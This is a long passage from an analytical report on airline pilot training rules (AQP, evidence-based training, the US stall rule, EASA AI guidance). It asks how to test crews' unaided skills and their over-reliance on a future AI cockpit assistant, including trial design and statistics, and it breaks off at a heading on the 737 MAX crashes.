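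Recurrent checks usually give every pilot the same exercises, so pilots know what is coming and prepare for it. They may review the engine-failure procedure the night before and expect an engine to fail on the second take-off. A pass then shows that a pilot can perform the procedure when ready for it, but it is weaker evidence that the pilot could do so when the failure is unexpected. Casner and colleagues found this kind of gap in a 2013 study, in which pilots handled the same emergencies worse when they were presented in an unfamiliar form.

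An airline can reduce the problem by standardising the difficulty and the grading instead of the events. For example, it could write twelve scenarios, try them out with crews until they are about equally hard, and draw one for each check. The pilots would know what standard they had to meet but not which scenario they would face. This takes far more work than a fixed list, because someone has to write the scenarios, test them and replace them once they become known. The scenarios will also never be exactly equal in difficulty. The main reforms of the past 35 years have all moved some way in this direction.

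### The Advanced Qualification Program

The FAA introduced the Advanced Qualification Program (AQP) in 1990 as a voluntary alternative to the standard programme, and most large US airlines now use it. An airline first divides pilots' work on each aircraft type into tasks and sets a standard for each task. It then designs training to help pilots meet those standards, collects data on their performance, and revises the training when the data show a weakness. The FAA approves the programme and receives the data without the pilots' names.

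Under the AQP, pilots go through a repeating cycle of training and evaluation. The cycle lasts up to 24 months at first, and the FAA can extend it to 36 if the airline demonstrates that this is justified. Each cycle contains at least two evaluation periods. A visit to the training centre usually includes several kinds of exercise:

- **First look.** The crew flies selected manoeuvres before any briefing or practice on them, so that the airline can see how well the skills have lasted since the previous visit.
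- **Manoeuvres.** Pilots practise individual skills, such as handling an engine failure, and an evaluator confirms that they meet the standard.
- **Line-oriented flight training.** A complete crew flies a realistic trip from the flight papers to the parking stand. The instructor doesn't interrupt, and the crew has to live with its decisions.
- **Line operational evaluation.** The crew flies another realistic trip, and this time the evaluator grades it.

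Designers build the graded trip from "event sets", each with a trigger, some complications and a list of what a good crew would do. One might begin with a hydraulic leak, then thunderstorms approach the destination and the controller offers a shorter runway. The evaluator grades how the two pilots share the work, gather information and make decisions, as well as how they fly.

This is much closer than a list of manoeuvres to the work that an AI assistant would take over. It can still be predictable, because crews tell each other what happened and an airline may use the same trip for a whole season. FAA-funded researchers developed software that assembles many different trips from event sets of known difficulty, which would let an airline vary the trip without changing the standard.

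The first look matters even more for premise 4. It measures what a pilot can still do after months on the line, whereas an ordinary check after a warm-up measures refreshed skills. If performance on a manoeuvre has dropped, the airline can shorten the interval or add practice. An airline could use the first look in the same way to test how well pilots plan a diversion with the assistant off. But it only reveals fading in the skills that someone has chosen to measure, and airlines have not yet had an AI assistant to account for.

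### The US rule on stalls and upsets

After the Colgan Air crash near Buffalo in 2009, Congress told the FAA to require better training for stalls and upsets, meaning unintended and dangerous attitudes or speeds. The result was a regulation called 14 CFR 121.423, which the FAA issued in 2013. Airlines had until March 2019 to comply. Pilots must practise, in an advanced simulator:

- slow flight, by hand
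- loss of reliable airspeed, by hand
- an instrument departure and arrival, by hand
- recovery from upsets
- recovery from a bounced landing
- recovery from a full stall, with an instructor guiding them.

Several of these exercises cover what earlier training left out. The co-pilots of Air France flight 447 had never practised flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings, and for years airline pilots had practised only the approach to a stall. The rule is also a precedent for training without AI assistants because it requires pilots to work without automation they normally use.

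The FAA rule requires training in full stalls but not an unannounced test. An instructor guides pilots through the stall, so they know it is coming, and the exercise doesn't reveal who would fail to use the technique when surprised. In an FAA experiment with 45 Boeing 737 pilots, published while airlines were still preparing for the rule, only ten handled a surprise stall well in every respect. Repeating the experiment with pilots trained under the rule would be very informative.

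Ten years passed between the crash and the deadline. The developer of an AI assistant might release dozens of versions in that time, so a rule that listed particular errors for pilots to practise handling would probably be out of date before it took effect. A rule about skills, such as planning a diversion unaided, would stay relevant for longer.

### Evidence-based training

In Europe, an airline can replace the standard checks with evidence-based training (EBT) under rule ORO.FC.231. EBT came from an international effort to learn from accidents, incidents and flight data what crews have trouble with, and ICAO published a manual on it in 2013. Its premise is that training should develop general competencies that apply to many situations, instead of repeating the same few emergencies.

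Airlines can adopt it in two forms. In the "mixed" form, which EASA has allowed since 2015, part of the recurrent training changes but the traditional checks remain. In the "baseline" form, which followed from EU legislation in 2020, EBT replaces the airline and licence checks. ICAO's model has 48 simulator hours over three years, which is about the 16 a year that many European pilots already get. Pilots attend two modules a year, and each module has three phases:

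1. **Evaluation.** The crew flies a realistic trip without interruption. The instructor grades the pilots and notes what each needs to work on.
2. **Manoeuvres training.** The pilots practise demanding handling tasks, such as an engine failure at take-off, until they reach the standard. The instructor coaches them.
3. **Scenario-based training.** The crew deals with varied problems, and the instructor concentrates on the weaknesses seen in the evaluation. This is the longest phase.

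The programme covers some topics in every module, some once a year and some once every three years. Surprise is a separate topic. ICAO's manual recommends varying the type and timing of events so that pilots don't learn the scenarios. It also recommends that programme designers plan the variation, because leaving it to each instructor would be unfair to pilots. This approach aims to provide the benefits of varied practice while keeping a common standard. The best evidence for those benefits is the 2018 experiment by Landman and colleagues.

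The instructor grades each pilot on nine competencies: applying knowledge, applying procedures, communication, managing the flight path with automation, managing it by hand, leadership and teamwork, problem solving and decision-making, situation awareness, and managing workload. Each competency has a list of observable behaviours. Those for decision-making include looking for accurate information from suitable sources and considering more than one option.

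Grades run from 1 to 5 and depend on how many of the behaviours the pilot showed, how often they showed them when needed, and how safe the outcome was. A 2 is the minimum acceptable grade and a 3 is adequate. A pilot who gets a 1 can't return to line flying without further training and another assessment. EASA's *EBT Manual* (2024), which is guidance and not part of the rules, describes grades 1 and 2 as the key ones and a 3 as among the most common.

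These competencies include nearly everything a crew would need if its AI assistant failed. A pilot who gets a 2 for problem solving would get practice at it, whereas the traditional check might never have revealed the weakness.

But the grades would become harder to interpret once an assistant was in the cockpit. Suppose the assistant recommends the right airport and gives good reasons, and the crew accepts the advice, briefs it clearly and lands safely. The instructor sees accurate information, several options and a safe outcome, and might reasonably award a 4 for decision-making. That grade would reflect the crew and the assistant together, and the pilots alone might have earned either a 4 or a 2. Good grades could hide skill fade for years unless some evaluations took place with the assistant off.

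### Whether instructors agree

Grading "situation awareness" leaves more room for opinion than measuring how many knots a pilot flew above the target speed. If instructors grade very differently, an airline can't tell whether a low grade reflects a weak pilot or a strict instructor. The EBT rules therefore require airlines to measure and improve how well instructors agree with one another and with a reference standard, which EASA calls concordance.

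EASA suggests having instructors grade the same scripted videos or flight recordings, for which the airline has already agreed on the correct grades. Over three years, the material should cover every competency at two or more levels of performance, and no instructor should see the same material twice. The manual calls an instructor who grades too strictly a "butcher", one who grades too leniently "Santa Claus", one who gives nearly everybody a 3 "lazy", and one who gives too many 1s and 5s "crazy".

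Simply counting how often two instructors agree can mislead. Suppose each of them gives 80 per cent of pilots a 3 and the rest a 2 (the figures are invented). Even if they handed out these grades at random, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 per cent, of pilots. If they actually agree on 80 per cent, that sounds good but is not much better than chance. Cohen's kappa, one of the statistics that the manual recommends, corrects for this:

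kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. EASA sets no minimum level of concordance but expects airlines to show improvement over time. This is understandable for a new system, but without a minimum, two airlines' grades may not be comparable.

Instructors would probably find it especially hard to agree on how well a crew checks an AI assistant. One instructor might be satisfied that the crew compared several routes, as pilots did in the rerouting experiment by Layton and colleagues, while another might notice that the crew judged the computer's route too leniently. An airline would need videos of such cases, with agreed grades, before it could assess this skill fairly.

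AI may also be used in grading, since EASA lists assessment of training performance among its possible uses. According to Halldale's *Heads of Training Push for AI Oversight; EASA Sets Out Its Response*, training managers at a recent industry meeting wanted AI to support instructors without replacing them, and feared a "cognitive erosion" in which people lose the ability to think critically on their own. An instructor who relies on software to judge whether a pilot depends on it may miss the same things the pilot misses.

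### Hand-flying on normal flights

Because simulator sessions are so few, regulators have also looked to everyday flying for practice. In a January 2016 report on the growing use of cockpit automation, the US Transportation Department's Inspector General found that the FAA could not readily determine how often airline pilots had a chance to fly by hand, and had not ensured that airlines' training gave enough attention to manual flying. The FAA agreed with the Inspector General's recommendations to set standards for judging whether pilots get enough opportunity to develop, keep and demonstrate manual flying skills, and to issue guidance on how to train and evaluate pilots in monitoring.

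Premise 4 failed here at the level of the regulator. The auditors showed that the FAA lacked the information to know whether pilots flew badly, but they did not show that pilots did.

In 2017, the FAA issued a safety alert that encouraged airlines to adopt training and policies for maintaining manual skills. The stall and upset rule, which predates the audit, required additional hand-flying in the simulator from 2019. In November 2022, the FAA published Advisory Circular 120-123 on flight path management, which means planning, controlling and monitoring where the aircraft goes, whether a pilot or the autopilot is steering. It recommends that airlines train pilots in flight path management as a whole and give them opportunities to fly by hand on normal flights. An advisory circular describes what the FAA considers good practice, but airlines don't have to follow it.

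EASA is a little more cautious. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a revision of a 2013 bulletin known as SIB 2013-05R1, notes that airlines' policies vary widely. Some require full automation except for take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it below a certain height whenever they can. The bulletin encourages airlines to emphasise hand-flying in training and, "when feasible", in normal service. It says their manuals should set out when pilots may hand-fly, taking into account the phase of flight, workload, weather, traffic and the crew's experience. It also says airlines should use recorded flight data to see whether hand-flying leads to more or larger deviations, and adjust the policy.

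EASA mentions the FAA circular as useful but differs from it on one point. It reads the circular as suggesting extensive hand-flying on normal flights, and wants the conditions carefully assessed first. A pilot who hand-flies a busy arrival gets valuable practice but has less attention for everything else, and the pilot monitoring has more to watch. The bulletin isn't mandatory either, because EASA judged that the safety concern did not justify a directive, which airlines would have had to obey.

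Because both documents are voluntary, how much a pilot practices hand-flying still depends on the employer. At an airline that requires full automation, a first officer may hand-fly for only a few minutes per flight.

Neither document covers how pilots can maintain their planning or diagnosis skills without software. A similar policy for AI assistants might be easier to introduce than one for hand-flying, because the autopilot can keep flying while the crew plans a diversion before looking at the assistant's plan. The airline could choose suitable moments using much the same factors as the bulletin, and ask crews to record how much the two plans differed.

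### What EASA's AI guidance asks for

EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning is the text that comes closest to requiring unaided competence. Under it, the applicant, usually the company seeking approval for the system, should assess the risk that users will lose skills. The applicant should then identify the skills users need and provide ways to maintain them, such as practice in a controlled environment. At the end of the training programme, users' skills should be evaluated to see whether they are still adequate.

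That objective is close to premise 4, but EASA does not say how often to evaluate the skills or whether to do so with the system off, although it is hard to see how else to measure them. The measures should also match the system's level of AI. In EASA's example, a Level 2B system, which shares tasks with the crew more flexibly, should face stricter demands than a Level 2A system. An assistant that only advises is at Level 1, so it would presumably face lighter demands. That may be a mistake, because Casner's pilots were weakest at navigation and diagnosis, and a Level 1 assistant could take over much of that thinking without touching the controls.

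The concept paper is stricter about over-reliance, at least in its wording, which rules out any aviation system with the potential to create it. EASA treats reliance as over-reliance when users can no longer oversee the system, and wants tests to confirm that they still can. But a company runs these tests before the system enters service, with people who are new to it. Zhang and Reicherts found that over-reliance grew as people kept using a system that made recommendations, so a good result before approval may not last. Taken literally, the objective is also impossible to meet, because any useful advisory system has some potential to make people depend on it.

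EASA expects more errors of commission as systems move from advising on decisions to making them. It warns that users who rely heavily on AI may eventually forget to look up relevant information because they believe the AI "has it covered". For new skills, it wants theoretical and practical training, followed by mentoring on the job. It also wants a failing system to show users what went wrong and, where possible, offer a backup or a manual process. This helps only when the system can detect the failure, which it can't when it gives confident advice without a relevant fact. One possible safeguard in the paper is to let users switch the AI off if its wrong outputs distract them, but this works only if they can manage without the AI.

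A concept paper isn't binding by itself, but EASA said in its 2023 AI roadmap that it was already applying its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements for a particular design that the ordinary rules don't cover. EASA could therefore require the maker of a particular assistant to address skill fade before any general rule exists.

### The proposed rules

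EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. They cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that human-centred design and understandable outputs are key to ensuring operators know a system's limits and can step in safely. The proposal would initially limit how critical a function AI can perform. Pilots' unions want stricter limits on AI's authority.

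EASA told Halldale that certified systems would not be allowed to keep learning in service. Developers would have to train new versions separately and introduce them through a controlled, documented process. Assistants would then change only at known times, giving airlines a chance to revise their training exercises before crews used the new version.

The proposal does not change what pilots must do in recurrent training, because it creates a general framework without amending the existing rules for each part of aviation. A second proposal is meant to connect the framework to those rules. The terms of reference for the work, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list the air operations and aircrew regulations among those the agency intends to amend. These regulations contain the rules on airline training and pilot licences, so a requirement for unaided competence could appear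 there.

That proposal is late, or at least close to its deadline. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that it was due in 2026, and on 10 September 2026 Ryan described it as still to come. In slides on the transition from guidance to rules, Waller moves over-reliance from ethics to human factors but still lists de-skilling, gaps in competence and adapting training to AI among the objectives. The topic therefore remains under consideration, but listing it on a slide is far from requiring a check that a pilot can fail.

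Assistants that only advise a crew of two pilots are likely to come into use before Level 3 systems. EASA's draft concept paper of June 2026 moves to Level 3, which may make this ordinary case seem less urgent than it is.

The US FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is mainly about how to show that an AI system is safe. In it, the FAA favours introducing AI gradually and insists on treating it as a tool for which people remain responsible. The roadmap is a plan, not a regulation, and sets no standard for crews. ICAO requires checks twice a year whatever equipment an aircraft has, but does not appear to have adopted a standard on training with AI assistants.

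### Competence with the assistant removed

No rule in force in the United States or Europe specifically requires an airline crew to show that it can do its job with an AI assistant removed. This makes little practical difference for now, because airliners don't yet carry certified assistants of this kind and crews already take every check without one.

If an airline installed an assistant in its aircraft, its simulators would probably get one too, because they are supposed to match the aircraft. An examiner could then leave the assistant on, working perfectly, through every session. The crew would still fly the required engine failures, approaches and landings, so the airline would comply with the rules. But the sessions would no longer test whether the crew can diagnose problems and plan unaided, even though nobody had decided to stop testing this.

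Regulators could prevent this fairly easily. Rules already require pilots to fly certain manoeuvres by hand, and a similar rule could require them to handle one diversion and one unclear failure with the assistant off in each training cycle. The evaluation phase of EBT or the first look of an AQP would suit these events because pilots would not have had a chance to warm up. Airlines may need this training anyway. They can often dispatch an aircraft with certain equipment out of order, as EASA notes of the autopilot. If the same applies to an assistant, some crews will fly without it on routine flights.

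A rule that requires testing crews with wrong advice from the assistant would be much harder to write than one that requires testing them with the assistant off. Examiners would have to agree on how obvious the error should be, how soon a competent crew should notice it, and whether a crew that picks the right airport for the wrong reason has passed. Pilots would also soon learn which false recommendation examiners were using that season. Regulators may therefore be tempted to require only tests with the assistant off, which would leave over-reliance untested.

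## How to measure whether the training works

Premise 5 requires evidence good enough to count the crew as a backup. An airline that adds unaided practice to its simulator sessions therefore needs to know how the same pilots would do months later, on an ordinary flight, when the assistant fails or recommends the wrong airport. Pilots' opinions of the training and instructors' grades are quick to collect, but they don't directly measure this.

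### Five levels of evidence

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' opinions | Whether the training seemed clear and relevant | Whether anyone performs better |
| Performance in the same session | Whether pilots can do the exercise after coaching | Whether they can do anything else |
| Performance in a new scenario | Whether the skill transfers to different problems | How long it lasts |
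| Performance after months | Whether pilots retain the skill | Whether they would use it on a real flight |
| Events in airline service | How crews cope in real conditions | Usually, whether the training made the difference |

Pilots' opinions of their training are easy to collect, but they can be given too much weight. *An Experiment to Evaluate Transfer of Low-Cost Simulator-Based Upset-Recovery Training* (Rogers, Boquet and colleagues, 2009) cites a survey of pilots who had practised recovering from upsets in a modified Learjet. The pilots felt their ability had greatly improved, but most could not recall various details of what the course taught. They may still have been able to fly the recovery, since people can often do things they can't describe, but their confidence was a poor guide to what they remembered.

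Most experiments on new training methods for pilots tested the pilots within hours of the training. The 2018 experiment on varied practice used a new combination of failures, so it is good evidence of transfer, but it did not measure retention. An instructor who sees a crew improve within two hours has weaker evidence, because the crew may only be repeating what it has just been told.

Events in service matter most but are the hardest to interpret, because serious faults are rare and an airline that changes its training often changes its procedures or software in the same year.

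### From the simulator to the air

A new scenario in the same simulator is a weaker test than a real flight, because the practice and the test share any errors in the simulation. Rogers and colleagues found such an error when they taught student pilots to recover from steep or inverted attitudes, with ten hours in a classroom and ten on a desktop simulator. If the simulated aircraft stalled while pulling out of a dive, the pilot had to take all the load off the wings for a second or two, but in the real aircraft easing the stick forward slightly was enough. A pilot who had learned the simulator technique could score well in the simulator and then lose height unnecessarily in the air.

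The researchers then tested the students in real aircraft. A safety pilot put the aircraft into an upset while the student's eyes were closed, and the student had to recover. In the first round, trained pilots did better than untrained ones on six of nine measures, such as how quickly they used the throttle, but they lost just as much height. The researchers improved the course and tried again with 25 trained pilots and 26 untrained ones. From a steep upright dive, the trained pilots lost an average of 565 feet and the untrained pilots 728 feet. The training did transfer, but the students were still far from expert, since the best recovery during the safety pilots' preparation lost only 220 feet.

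*The Effect of Simulator Motion Cues on Initial Training of Airline Pilots* argues that a test of transfer must measure both how precisely pilots fly and how they use the controls. The first round also illustrates this, since researchers who had recorded only control inputs would have called the first course a success.

Researchers can also measure transfer by the flight hours it saves. In *Transfer of Training Effectiveness of Personal Computer-Based Aviation Training Devices*, Taylor, Lintern and colleagues (1997) looked at how much aeroplane time pilots saved in instrument training by practising on a computer first. To take invented figures, if pilots normally need ten hours in the air to reach the standard, but need eight after practising on the computer, the device has saved 20 per cent of the flight time.

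A desktop trainer may be a fair test of the calculations a crew makes when comparing airports, because the feel of the controls matters less for that task. It is a poorer test of whether pilots will think to do the calculations. Crews enter a simulator expecting trouble, but after many uneventful flights with an assistant they have good reason to expect its advice to be right.

### What to count

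In the training session described earlier, the assistant ignored the weakened brakes and recommended a runway that was too short. Researchers could score a crew's response to it in several ways:

- **Success or failure:** whether the crew lands within limits that the researchers set beforehand. This is the result that matters, but a crew can choose the right airport by luck.
- **Detection time:** how long the crew takes to question the advice, counted from the moment it has the information to do so.
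- **Independent cross-checks:** how often the pilots compare the assistant's figure with one from a source that doesn't depend on the assistant. Opening a page without comparing the numbers doesn't count.
- **Correct diagnosis:** whether the pilots can say what is wrong, here that the landing distance assumes normal brakes.

Researchers also need to count how often crews reject correct advice.

Detection time is a single, objective number, but it may not be enough on its own. In *Problem Solving/Decision Making and Procedures for Unexpected Events*, Pruchnicki, Key and Rao (2019) reviewed about 400 works on how people adapt to unexpected events and concluded that measuring this ability was still "largely unresolved". One proposal they describe is to time how long people take to recognise a problem, set new goals and find new resources.

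But a quick response can be wrong. The fastest way to deal with a recommendation is to accept it, and in the diversion study by Zhang and colleagues, the assistant sped up urgent decisions but also led pilots to overlook traffic. Average detection times can also mislead, because they leave out crews that never notice the problem. Suppose all ten crews in one group notice the short runway, after an average of six minutes. In another group, four crews notice after an average of two minutes and six never do. The second group looks three times as fast, even though most of its crews missed the problem. The 2018 experiment had a milder form of this flaw, since its average times left out the eight of its 20 pilots who didn't name the rudder failure.

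A better measure is the share of crews that notice the problem while they can still act. In the short-runway exercise, a crew that turned towards the wrong airport had seven and a half minutes before it had to turn back, so the researchers could count the crews that noticed within that time.

Tests should measure speed as well as accuracy. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 people worked on logic puzzles before, during and after a period when some could ask an AI for hints. The groups were equally accurate on the final, unaided puzzles, but people who had been able to get hints easily took an average of 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who never had the AI. Accuracy scores alone would not have shown this difference, and a crew short of fuel might not have the extra time.

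### How far instructors agree

A computer can record the time and the airport, but people have to judge whether a crew checked the advice properly. In Goldsmith, Johnson and colleagues' *As Assessment of Instructor/Evaluator's Inter-rater Reliability*, an undated study at a major US airline, 28 instructors watched the same 25-minute video of a crew and marked which of 29 actions the crew had carried out. On average, they agreed with the reference answers about 80 per cent of the time.

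The instructors' overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well they graded, because the crew had carried out 23 of the 29 actions, and an instructor who ticked every box without watching would have scored 79 per cent. The instructors did tell performed actions from omitted ones to some extent, ticking 83 per cent of the former and only 32 per cent of the latter. One of the omissions was a failure to anticipate low fuel, which 36 per cent of the instructors missed. The form was new to them and some of its wording was confusing, so practice might have helped. But crediting omitted actions is a problem for research on over-reliance, where the graders' main job is to spot checks that the crew didn't make.

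Newer figures are no better. Halldale's *EATS Data* (2025) reports an analysis of 2,662 ratings of standard videos. It was presented by Frank Steiner, whose company works on instructor agreement. When a video included a performance that the airline thought required more training (a 1 or 2 on the evidence-based training scale), 67.7 per cent of instructors identified some training need. But 28.2 per cent also identified one when the video included no such performance.

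Suppose, for illustration, that 100 in every 1,000 pilots need more training. Instructors with these error rates would identify 68 of them and miss 32. They would also send 254 of the other 900 for training they didn't need. Only about one in five of the pilots they picked would need more training. A trial that used such grades as its main result could easily miss a real benefit of training.

Agreement on the grade isn't enough either. When Weber, Roth and colleagues asked three pairs of airline captains to assess two videos, the assessors sometimes gave the same grade for different reasons, or different grades for the same reasons. One examiner might give a 3 to a crew that chose a good airport slowly, and another might give a 3 to a crew that was decisive but checked nothing, though those crews need different training. Researchers should therefore have at least two people score each recording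 separately, without knowing how the crew trained, and should note the specific actions behind each grade.

### What twenty pilots can show

In the 2018 experiment, 9 of the 10 pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with 2 of the 10 with predictable practice. Fisher's exact test calculates how likely a gap at least this large would be if the type of practice made no difference. Eleven of the 20 pilots landed on the runway, and there are 167,960 ways to choose 11 pilots from 20. In 460 of these, nine or more of the 11 are in the varied group, and in another 460, nine or more are in the predictable group. The chance is therefore 920 ÷ 167,960, or about 0.005, so the type of practice probably did make a difference.

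The size of the difference is much less certain. The Wilson interval gives a range of success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. If a share *p* of *n* pilots succeed, the 95 per cent interval is

[*p* + z²/2*n* ± z√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + z²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + z²/*n*), where z = 1.96

For 9 out of 10, this gives about 60 to 98 per cent, and for 2 out of 10, about 6 to 51 per cent. Together, these ranges imply that varied practice could have raised the success rate by anywhere from about 27 to 87 percentage points. The size of the gain matters to an airline deciding how much simulator time to use for this training.

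These ranges account only for chance. Fifteen of the 20 pilots came from one airline, and all of them flew a simulated light aircraft, so the result might differ for pilots from other airlines or in other aircraft.

### Three hundred tests without a failure

Showing that one kind of training beats another is easier than showing that crews almost never fail. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of crews would miss a particular error, an airline would need to test about 300 crews without a single failure. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of *n* crews in a row passing would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent when *n* reaches 299.

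Fewer tests provide only weak evidence, even if crews pass them all. After 30 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10 per cent, and after ten it could be about 26 per cent. Even good crews can also fall short of the requirement. Crews that fail on average once in 200 times have a 78 per cent chance of at least one failure in 300 tests, and the airline would then need more tests to make its case.

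The tests also have to be independent. Testing thirty crews ten times each doesn't provide 300 independent results, because a weak crew is likely to fail repeatedly and a crew that has already seen the surprise event will look for it. The events need to vary too, because testing 300 crews on missing brakes measures only whether crews catch missing brakes.

### A trial of unaided practice

No study has yet tested whether unaided practice protects airline crews who have used an AI assistant for months. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes a way to study a similar problem, whether people who check claims with AI can later do so alone. A trial for airlines could borrow several of its features:

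1. Every crew plans an unaided diversion in the simulator before it gets the assistant, so that the researchers know where it started.
2. The researchers randomly assign half the crews to their usual recurrent training and half to the same training with added unaided practice.
3. All the crews use the assistant on normal flights for at least six months.
4. At a routine simulator visit, each crew flies three diversions that it hasn't seen before: one with the assistant working, one with it absent and one with it giving wrong advice. Nobody tells the crew which to expect.
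5. Some of the crews return six months later for new tests.

The flight with wrong advice should come last, because a crew that has just noticed the assistant's mistake may reject good advice on the next flight. The order of the other two flights can be random. The researchers should also rotate the diversions, so that the closed-runway diversion, for example, sometimes comes with the assistant and sometimes without it. Otherwise they could mistake the difficulty of a diversion for an effect of the assistant.

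The flights without the assistant provide a baseline for measuring over-reliance. If 10 per cent of crews choose a runway that is too short when they plan alone, and 40 per cent do so when the assistant recommends it, the advice accounts for about 30 percentage points of the error rate.

The extra simulator hours might help by themselves, so if the airline can afford it, a third group should spend the same additional time with the assistant on. Another useful group would practise with wrong advice, because in the life-support experiments, practice with one type of failure did little to protect people from another.

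The researchers have to decide in advance which crews to exclude, because exclusions can distort the results. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems, some with help from GPT-5, and then took the AI away without warning. In their first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57 per cent of the remaining problems, compared with 74 per cent for the others. But the researchers had excluded people who did badly in the earlier problems, and weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. In a second experiment, they screened people with a test before anyone had AI, and those who then used AI scored 71 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for the others. Other details changed too, but much of the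 original gap may have come from who was left in each group. In an airline trial, the researchers could use the baseline test to screen crews, and they should try to test every crew they assigned, including those that skipped the practice.

The trial would have to be much bigger than the experiments so far. Suppose half the crews with the usual training catch the wrong advice, and added practice would raise this to 70 per cent. The researchers would need about 93 crews in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. To allow for a fifth of the crews dropping out, they would have to recruit 117 per group, or 468 pilots in all. A large airline brings far more pilots than that to its simulators every year.

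Until airliners carry certified assistants, researchers could start with a prototype in repeated simulator sessions, but crews would use it for hours rather than hundreds of flights.

### The unaided gap

The trial would also measure the unaided gap, which is a crew's performance with a working assistant minus its performance without one. If crews handle 90 per cent of diversions well with the assistant and 60 per cent alone, the gap is 30 points. A large gap suggests that losing the assistant would hurt, so an airline might reasonably set out to shrink it. But it can shrink for a bad reason, as these invented figures show:

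| | With the assistant | Without it | Unaided gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Training that improves unaided skill | 90% | 75% | 15 points |
| Training that makes crews distrust the assistant | 75% | 60% | 15 points |

Training can halve the gap between how well crews perform with the assistant and without it by making them better when the assistant fails, or merely by making them worse when it works. The gap can also grow without any loss of skill. If an update to the assistant raises crews' performance with it from 90 to 96 per cent, the gap widens by six points even though they perform just as well alone.

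Trattner calls the same quantity "Tool-Removal Cost", warns that it doesn't measure dependence or skill loss, and recommends reporting both scores beside it. The unaided score matters more to an airline that counts on the crew as a backup. The airline can't infer that score from how well crews do with help. In the logic-puzzle experiment, Wu and colleagues predicted people's final performance from their performance while the AI was available, and the predictions were too high for those who had used it.

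An airline would also want to know that the added practice did no harm when the assistant was working. A small trial can easily miss a drop in scores, so failing to find a significant one isn't enough. As Trattner advises, the researchers should decide beforehand how large a drop would be acceptable, perhaps five points, and then check whether the whole margin of error lies within that limit. The gap also leaves out the flights with wrong advice, so those flights need a separate score.

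### Flight data and training records

Once the trial is over, an airline could keep monitoring its pilots with data it already collects. In flight-data monitoring, software searches the recordings from routine flights for deviations such as a fast approach or a late descent. The recordings cover thousands of flights by pilots who aren't performing for an examiner, so the airline can use them to check whether hand-flying is becoming less precise. But it can't tell from them why a crew chose an airport, or whether the crew checked the landing distance first.

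An assistant could fill part of that gap by logging what it recommended, when the crew opened the supporting information and what the crew did. If pilots took 40 seconds to accept a recommended diversion in January and five by December, the airline would have a reason to test them for over-reliance, though they might only have become quicker at checking. Ordinary flights also rarely show how pilots respond to seriously wrong advice. If such advice came up once in 100,000 flights, collecting 300 examples would take 30 million flights.

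Training records give more direct evidence of these skills. IATA's *Competency-Based Training and Assessment (CBTA) Expansion within the Aviation System*, a white paper from the airlines' trade association, describes the data collected in European evidence-based training besides grades, including the behaviours the instructor saw and the threats and errors that came up. The behaviours are probably the most useful. One of them is checking information for gross errors, and an airline could compare how often crews do this with the assistant on and off. It would have to record the two sets of sessions separately, since IATA warns that mixing data from different kinds of training can corrupt the results.

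According to IATA, aviation safety data still includes very little training data. Linking training records to flight data could help an airline learn whether pilots who plan diversions poorly in the simulator also accept advice faster in flight. But pilots who fear punishment may stop reporting mistakes or avoid the assistant when they know it is recording them. IATA describes rules under which a third party acceptable to both the airline and the pilots can control access to the data. That party could replace names with codes, so that researchers can follow the same pilot from the simulator to regular flights without knowing the pilot's identity.

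## How far a safety case can count on the crew

Aircraft makers already have to say how pilots will respond when equipment fails, because that response affects how reliable the equipment must be. They have often assumed the response instead of measuring it, and two Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed how dangerous that can be. An AI assistant raises the same problem for premise 5, which requires evidence good enough to count the crew as a backup.

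### How an assumed response enters a design

Engineers list the ways a system could fail and rate the effect of each failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The worse the rating, the rarer the failure has to be. As a rule of thumb, a major failure may happen no more than once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one once in 10 million and a catastrophic one once in a billion. Rating a failure as major instead of hazardous therefore allows it to happen a hundred times as often.

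The rating depends partly on how well the crew responds, as it does with bad advice from an assistant. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published by the US National Transportation Safety Board in September 2019, explains that FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume pilots would respond appropriately, partly on the basis that the controls and warnings minimized crew errors. The guidance gave no clear direction on failures that set off several alerts at once.

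### What Boeing assumed

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added software called MCAS to counter this. It moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. In the original design, a high reading from either of the two angle sensors was enough to activate it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

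Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as major. According to the NTSB, the rating rested on these assumptions, among others:

- Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
- This would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls.
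- They would follow the procedure they had memorised for the failure.

The memorised procedure was for a "runaway stabiliser". Pilots switch off the electric trim with two cutout switches and turn a wheel by hand instead.

Boeing used an engineering simulator to test how pilots would respond, but made the stabiliser move without simulating a cause, such as a faulty sensor. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the controls get heavier and saw the nose drop, and all of these signs pointed to the same procedure.

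### What the crews faced

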